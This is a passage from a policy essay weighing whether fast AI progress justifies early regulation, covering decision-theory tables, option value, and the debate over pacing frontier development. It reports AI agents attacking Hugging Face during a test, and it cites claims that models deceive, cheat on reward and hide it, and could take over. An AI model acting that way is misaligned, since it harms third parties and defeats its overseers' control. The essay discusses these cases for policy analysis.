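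The accord was quick because it required neither legislation nor enforcement. Since it cannot be enforced, the lag has not ended by the definition used here. Companies can also abandon their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported.

AI shares some of the conditions that made the other responses fast. Governments would have to deal with only a few frontier companies, as they did with CFCs. But DuPont could expect to sell a replacement, whereas an AI company that holds back its best model has no equally profitable product to offer. AI also has nothing like a daily death count. The Hugging Face attack was alarming, but most people could not see its effects, and governments had few existing powers to use. A disaster might create political will within days, but it would not provide trained inspectors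 or tested standards, which governments had partly built up before the pandemic.

### What the UN panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its main finding on governance is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This is close to Collingridge's first problem, with less time to solve it. The panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and suggests harder tests, better methods for looking inside models, and continued monitoring after release.

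It finds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but few come with any measurement of their real effects. A government can therefore catch up formally by passing a law without knowing whether the law has made anyone safer.

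The report is weaker evidence on speed. It states that traditional policymaking has not kept pace, but its only reference for this is a project about what AI might look like in ten years. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the evidence dilemma. Yoshua Bengio led that work and co-chairs the panel, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The panel's mandate also forbids it to prescribe policy. UN Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel launched its report, according to UN News (2026). That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from the findings, but it is his judgment and not a scientific result.

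The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. At current rates, the task lengths given in its first report will have doubled once or twice by then. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs in between.

### Laws that already apply

Existing law often governs a new capability before anybody passes a law about AI, and all these counts leave that out. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. By the end of September it had fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

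Other old laws have worked too. In spring 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to block it for about a month. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Laws against fraud, discrimination and hacking also apply when people use AI.

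*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, which regulators can then address with familiar tools. The 63 months between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement therefore overstate how long Europeans went without protection, especially from ordinary wrongs such as deception and misuse of personal data.

Existing law does much less about harms that are very large or that regulators want to prevent. Liability applies only after the damage, and only if the victim can prove who caused it. A court also can't make a company pay more than it has. A developer with $50 billion in assets that risks causing $1 trillion of damage would pay at most 5% of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Most older laws also don't require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities or to tell a government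 what they found. Those duties are much of what the newer laws add.

The Hugging Face attack exposed one of these gaps. The main American law against hacking dates from 1986 and punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. It would be hard to apply here, because hundreds of AI agents broke in and, as far as anyone has shown, no one at OpenAI intended them to.

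## Whether speed is a reason to act now

Speed alone does not make action urgent. Computer-game graphics improved enormously between 1995 and 2010, and no government had to respond. But an asteroid due to hit the Earth in thirty years would call for urgent action even if nothing about it was changing, because a mission to deflect it could take many years to build and many more to work.

Speed makes action urgent only if the possible harm is serious, the response needs lead time, and waiting would do more harm than acting on poor information. If the response needed no lead time, a government could start once the danger was obvious. AI laws have taken between two and six years to go from first draft or first warning to enforcement, so most of them need lead time. People disagree much more about how serious the harm could be and how much damage waiting would do.

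### Two speeds and two choices

Suppose AI progress over the next three years will be either fast or slow, and a government can pass a safety law now or wait until it knows which. If progress is fast, AI will do $100 billion of damage, and a law already in force would prevent half of it. If progress is slow, there will be time to prevent the damage later at little cost. Passing the law now costs $10 billion either way, because officials who don't yet know what they are regulating will burden some harmless products. The total costs, in billions of dollars, are:

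| | Progress is fast | Progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability of fast progress, acting now saves 40 with probability p and wastes 10 with probability 1 − p. It is the better choice when 40p > 10(1 − p), or when p is above 20%. More generally, let B be what early action saves if progress is fast and R what it wastes if progress is slow. Acting now is better when p exceeds

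p\* = R/(R + B)

These invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the costs:

| Case | B | R | Acting now is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Damage is $1 trillion, and the law still prevents half | 490 | 10 | 2% |
| A reporting rule costs 1 and prevents 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| A late law would still prevent 40 of the 50 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The policy slows development and costs 40 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
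| The law is badly aimed and prevents only 12 | 2 | 10 | 83% |

Two people who put the chance of fast progress at 30% and 70% would make the same choice in five of these six cases, and would disagree only about the law that still works if it is passed late. Better forecasts of AI progress are therefore often less useful to a government than better estimates of what a policy would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

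### Keeping options open

In the table, both choices are final, but some decisions are much harder to undo than others. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this matters because keeping a choice open until more is known has value, known as option value.

A hypothetical dam would be worth $60 million but would flood a valley. The unflooded valley is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, and biologials will know which in a year. Its expected value is $50 million, so a simple comparison favors building the dam. But if the government waits, it can keep the valley if it is valuable and build the dam if it isn't. Even if delaying the dam by a year costs $5 million, the expected value of waiting is (100 + 55)/2, or $77.5 million. The government should therefore wait, because flooding the valley is irreversible.

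For AI, irreversibility can be a reason to act early or to wait. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so regulators who suspect that a model is dangerous have good reason to act before publication. They have the same reason to act before any accident that would end human control of AI. But a law can also be hard to reverse. Congress took 38 years to change its ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, and a bad AI law could last as long. Economists who study climate policy found the same conflict, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but closing a power station too early is also a permanent loss.

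Waiting has option value only if the government learns something while it can still act. If the biologists' study would reveal nothing, the government should build the dam at once, because the best it could do after a year would be to build it for $55 million. A government that waits for better evidence about AI should be able to say who is collecting that evidence and when it will arrive.

Legislators can also make a rule easier to reverse. They give up much less flexibility with a law that expires after three years unless they renew it than with a permanent one. But companies may put off expensive safety work in the hope that the law will lapse.

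### Weitzman's argument about extreme damage

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely disasters can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. A simple version of his argument uses the power law P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, with X now standing for damage. Disasters at least k times as bad as the smallest one contribute k^(1−α) of the expected damage. For disasters at least 1,000 times as bad as the smallest, this gives:

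| α | Chance that a disaster is this bad | Share of expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |

Few data exist on very large disasters, so nobody can reliably tell whether α is 1.1 or 1.5. A government that ignored disasters at least 1,000 times as bad as the smallest might be ignoring half of the expected harm if α is 1.1, or 3% of it if α is 1.5.

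Weitzman went further in his own theorem by assuming that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If warming of X reduces consumption to e^(−X), an extra dollar is worth e^(ηX), where η measures how much poverty raises its value. The chance of extreme warming falls only as a power of X, and an exponential always outgrows a power, so the expected value of that dollar is infinite for every α. Taken literally, this result means people should give up almost everything today to have a little more in the worst future. Weitzman instead thought it showed that the right sacrifice depends on how one limits the worst case, something economists know very little about.

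William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach total ruin. People who valued money this way would pay any amount to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, and nobody behaves like that. Robert Pindyck added that if the value has a limit, a heavy tail doesn't guarantee a case for drastic action, and there can be a case for it even when the tail is thin. Society also faces several possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and can't spend nearly everything on each of them.

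These criticisms defeat the infinite version of Weitzman's argument. The finite version survives, but it doesn't settle which AI policy a government should choose, because the policy's own risks may have a heavy tail too. If slowing down American companies let a dictatorship build the most powerful AI first, that could also be a catastrophe. The argument works best for measures that couldn't plausibly cause a disaster themselves, such as safety testing.

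### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" that the UN panel described comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The dilemma is that waiting too long is dangerous, but a government that acts early on limited evidence may adopt rules that don't work and then be stuck with them.

All regulators face some version of this problem, but it is worse in AI because the evidence goes out of date quickly. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. If the time horizons of the best models were doubling every four months, they had doubled about twice by then. Much of the other evidence belongs to the companies, which decide what outsiders can see.

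Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can become an excuse for delay, as it did when tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer. They recommended starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document risks and report incidents. Such rules resolve part of the dilemma, because a government doesn't need to know how dangerous AI is before it requires companies to help find out, but they don't help with a danger that would give no warning.

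### Four kinds of response

"Acting now" can mean very different things, and the case for each depends on its own costs.

Measuring AI's progress and risks is the least burdensome option. Governments could require companies to report serious incidents, safety test results and how much AI contributes to their research. Little would be lost if progress turned out to be slow.

Building capacity means hiring technical staff, writing standards and preparing defenses. This takes time, so it gains more from an early start than other responses do. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the US government's AI institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Matching Britain would cost about $70 million more. If there were a 20% chance of $100 billion in damage, the extra spending would pay for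 itself if it prevented 0.35% of that damage. Britain has begun adding capacity. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the AI Security Institute is due to propose international technical standards before the G-20 meets in Miami this month, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports.

A rule with a threshold takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level, so legislators can pass it now without predicting when AI will get there. In the decision table, suppose preparing such a rule costs 1, with a further cost of 10 only if progress is fast. Acting now would then cost 61 if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. That is better than waiting whenever p is above 2.5%, compared with 20% for the ordinary law.

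This advantage depends on good tests. If the test misses half of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in a fifth of the harmless ones, the required probability rises to about 14%. Companies may also interpret a threshold in their own favor. Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, have already disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds.

The choice of trigger matters too. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Regulators care more directly about dangerous abilities, which are hard to test for. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed using both. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), models above a compute threshold would need independent testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government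 could block the release of any that failed. Using compute first seems sensible, because it only decides which models need a closer look.

Slowing development has greater drawbacks than the other responses. It delays useful products along with dangerous ones, and it can make one country's companies fall behind another's. It therefore needs stronger evidence than the others, and people argued about it the most in 2026.

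### The case for pacing

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that automated research will make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because society "may need the option to buy time", but they don't call for a slowdown now. This is a modest argument from option value, since working out how to verify a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to having one.

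They say competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own. Each company might prefer that everyone went slower, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that such measures would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

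He also asked what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks the pause that more than a thousand people called for in a 2023 letter would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes "even an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

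This is a better argument for slowing down than speed alone, because it includes what people would learn. But Amodei gives no evidence that safety research would make enough progress in a year or two, and if a slowdown also delayed more instructive models, some of that research would be harder.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute, argued in his Hinton Lectures that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over from people within three years. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stresses that this is a subjective judgment, not based on a model. He expects progress to speed up as AI automates research, and argues that current training methods reward models for high scores, which teaches some of them to cheat and hide it. He would probably slow AI development now, until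 governments and companies have the security and oversight they need to stop it later.

Christiano's case doesn't depend on Weitzman's argument about remote catastrophes, because he puts the chance of AI takeover at about 50%. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, and the real chance were 5%, almost any policy that substantially reduced the risk would be worthwhile. The dispute is therefore about whether his estimate is anywhere near right and whether slowing down would help.

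The AI Security Institute is more cautious about the probability but agrees about the state of the science. In a letter to Burnham quoted by The Straits Times, it wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham wants a "Manchester compact" that would keep people in control of AI, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts check them and ensure that the public benefits. G-20 leaders would agree to it on 27–28 November 2027. At a four-month doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about eightfold before then.

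Several groups want stronger measures than Amodei does. During the UN General Assembly in September, a group of organizations used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

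### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety standards that companies must meet before they advance further. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

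Anthropic has introduced a version of the speed limit. When a new model advances the frontier, the company must wait 14 days before using it to help develop future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

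A waiting period sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Suppose a company trains a model every three months and each model has to help build the next. Fitting three years of AI progress into one would then require a 5.6-fold gain from each generation. The 14-day wait would raise the required gain to about 7-fold. A 90-day wait would raise it to about 30-fold, making such an acceleration much less likely.

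The wait would delay research much less today than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If that model makes research 1.7 times as fast as people working alone, and its successor would make it twice as fast, a 90-day wait loses only about two weeks of progress. If the successor would make research eight times as fast, the same wait loses more than ten weeks. The restriction slows research more as AI contributes more, without anyone having to forecast when that will happen, which is a very attractive property for a policy that slows development.

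It also has obvious loopholes. A company could improve a model through many small updates and claim that none of them created a new model. The law would have to define which models advance the frontier, and inspectors would have to see how a company used its models internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but worries that they lack strong enforcement. He thinks a company could game its risk reports, and that companies haven't given independent evaluators all the access they promised.

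Companies can't simply agree on a pace among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises them on reducing the legal risk. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as the technology writer Michael Parekh notes, but Trump can veto what they pass.

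### The case against slowing down

Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His more serious argument is that slowing down would give China the advantage, as TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı* reports. Senator Tim Scott similarly argued that America must not lose the AI race, at the 3 December hearing transcribed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

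This is a strong objection to slowing American companies while others carry on. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's pause in the United States alone could use up the entire lead. His six-week delay equals between a ninth and a quarter of it. But Scott's committee was investigating how advanced Nvidia chips reached China despite export controls, and those controls are one way to preserve a lead that could then be used to work on safety. The objection is also weak against measuring or building capacity, because neither requires a company to slow down.

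Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS News in September that AI companies should go "as fast as we can". He also said they should never ship unsafe products. He considers safety an engineering problem that doesn't conflict with speed, and thinks companies can, without new laws, test their products thoroughly and hold back any that fail, according to the Korean article *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026).

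Huang is right that safety and speed often go together. An unreliable product is hard to sell, and faster computers make more testing possible. But holding back unsafe products would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. A company also doesn't pay for all the damage its product does to other people, so the market gives it too little reason to test. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, although he had said a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Nobody has the evidence to justify a probability of exactly zero.

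Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Individual delays like this have advantages, because a company knows its own model best and can act within a day. But the most careful companies delay the most, while the rest of the industry keeps going. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

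Advocates of resilience would focus on defense, as "AI as Normal Technology" recommends. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the leading companies do, so they want hospitals to patch their computers, laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, and regulators to keep their options open. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading company and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If the cost of building a dangerous model starts at $1 billion and falls tenfold a year, a group with $1 million can afford it after three years, so defenders have to finish their work by then.

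Resilience is a reason to act early, although people often present it as an alternative to doing so. It also helps if AI progresses slowly, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too. But some dangers may have no good defense, and a company's own AI system could cause harm before any buffer period begins.

### Racing ahead on the same trends

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reasoned from rapid AI progress to nearly the opposite conclusion from Christiano's. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together is roughly tenfold a year. After adding gains from turning chatbots into agents, he concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was strikingly plausible by 2027. He argued that such systems could then compress a decade of algorithmic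 progress into a year or less.

Aschenbrenner didn't think this called for a slowdown. He argued that the country that built superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States should secure its laboratories against Chinese spies, build enormous data centers and eventually run the effort as a government project. He also took safety seriously, and thought America would have time to be careful at the end if it led by a year or two, rather than a month or two.

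Faster progress makes a lead more valuable. If capabilities double every four months, a nine-month lead means capabilities about 5 times greater than the rival's. If they double every two months, it means about 23 times greater. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it up by slowing down. A country that had raced for years because it feared its rival would find it very hard to stop when it was about to win. Racing may also shrink the lead, because a rival that sees a huge American military project has strong reason to start its own and to try harder to steal the results.

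Aschenbrenner and Christiano agree about the speed of AI and mainly disagree about which danger is greater and whether rivals can cooperate. Evidence about doubling times can't settle either question. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares a text that warns of human extinction with Marc Andreessen's manifesto for rapid growth, and argues that both treat AI's path as fixed and so narrow the choice of policies. The paper uses only one text for each group, but its argument applies well to racing, because nobody tries to verify a treaty if everyone believes that a race is inevitable.

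### The costs of haste

In 1976 American officials feared that a new strain of swine flu, found at an army base, would cause a deadly pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. No pandemic came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease that can paralyze, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program for the government, criticized officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the disease spread.

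AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm because it affected one model and OpenAI could easily end it.

A false alarm doesn't prove that acting was a mistake. A government that acts whenever the chance of fast progress reaches 20% should expect to be wrong up to four times out of five, just as most people with house insurance never have a fire. But false alarms make people less willing to listen to later warnings. If the lost trust adds $10 billion to the cost of a false alarm in the original decision table, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 20% to 33%. This is another reason to start with measures that few people would notice if the danger never came.

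A hasty rule can also protect the companies it was meant to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that regulating frontier companies, which have many lawyers, would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, including those that build products on other companies' models, but it would still cover one that tried to catch up with the leading companies.

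Aviation, which Amodei takes as his model, shows that regulation can make an industry safer or shut out new companies. The Federal Aviation Administration checks whether aircraft are safe, and air travel became very safe under its supervision. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a major airline and approved none. Testing AI models resembles the FAA's job, but deciding how fast companies may improve them is uncomfortably close to the Board's, so a law that set the pace would need clear criteria and a way for new companies to enter. Anthropic's own waiting period is less of a barrier to new companies because it applies to models that advance the frontier and so restricts the leaders most.

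Many people who argue about speed have money at stake. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful is also good advertising. Huang's interest is equally plain, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. He told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America "must win the global AI competition".

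A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. One test is whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it weren't true. A chief executive gives up little by issuing a general warning, so the warning is weak evidence. Anthropic gave up more by going six weeks without training its next model, although outsiders can't tell how much of that delay it would have needed anyway. Public test results and METR's November assessment are better evidence than either, even with the redactions. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and the danger Amodei describes strengthens that objection.
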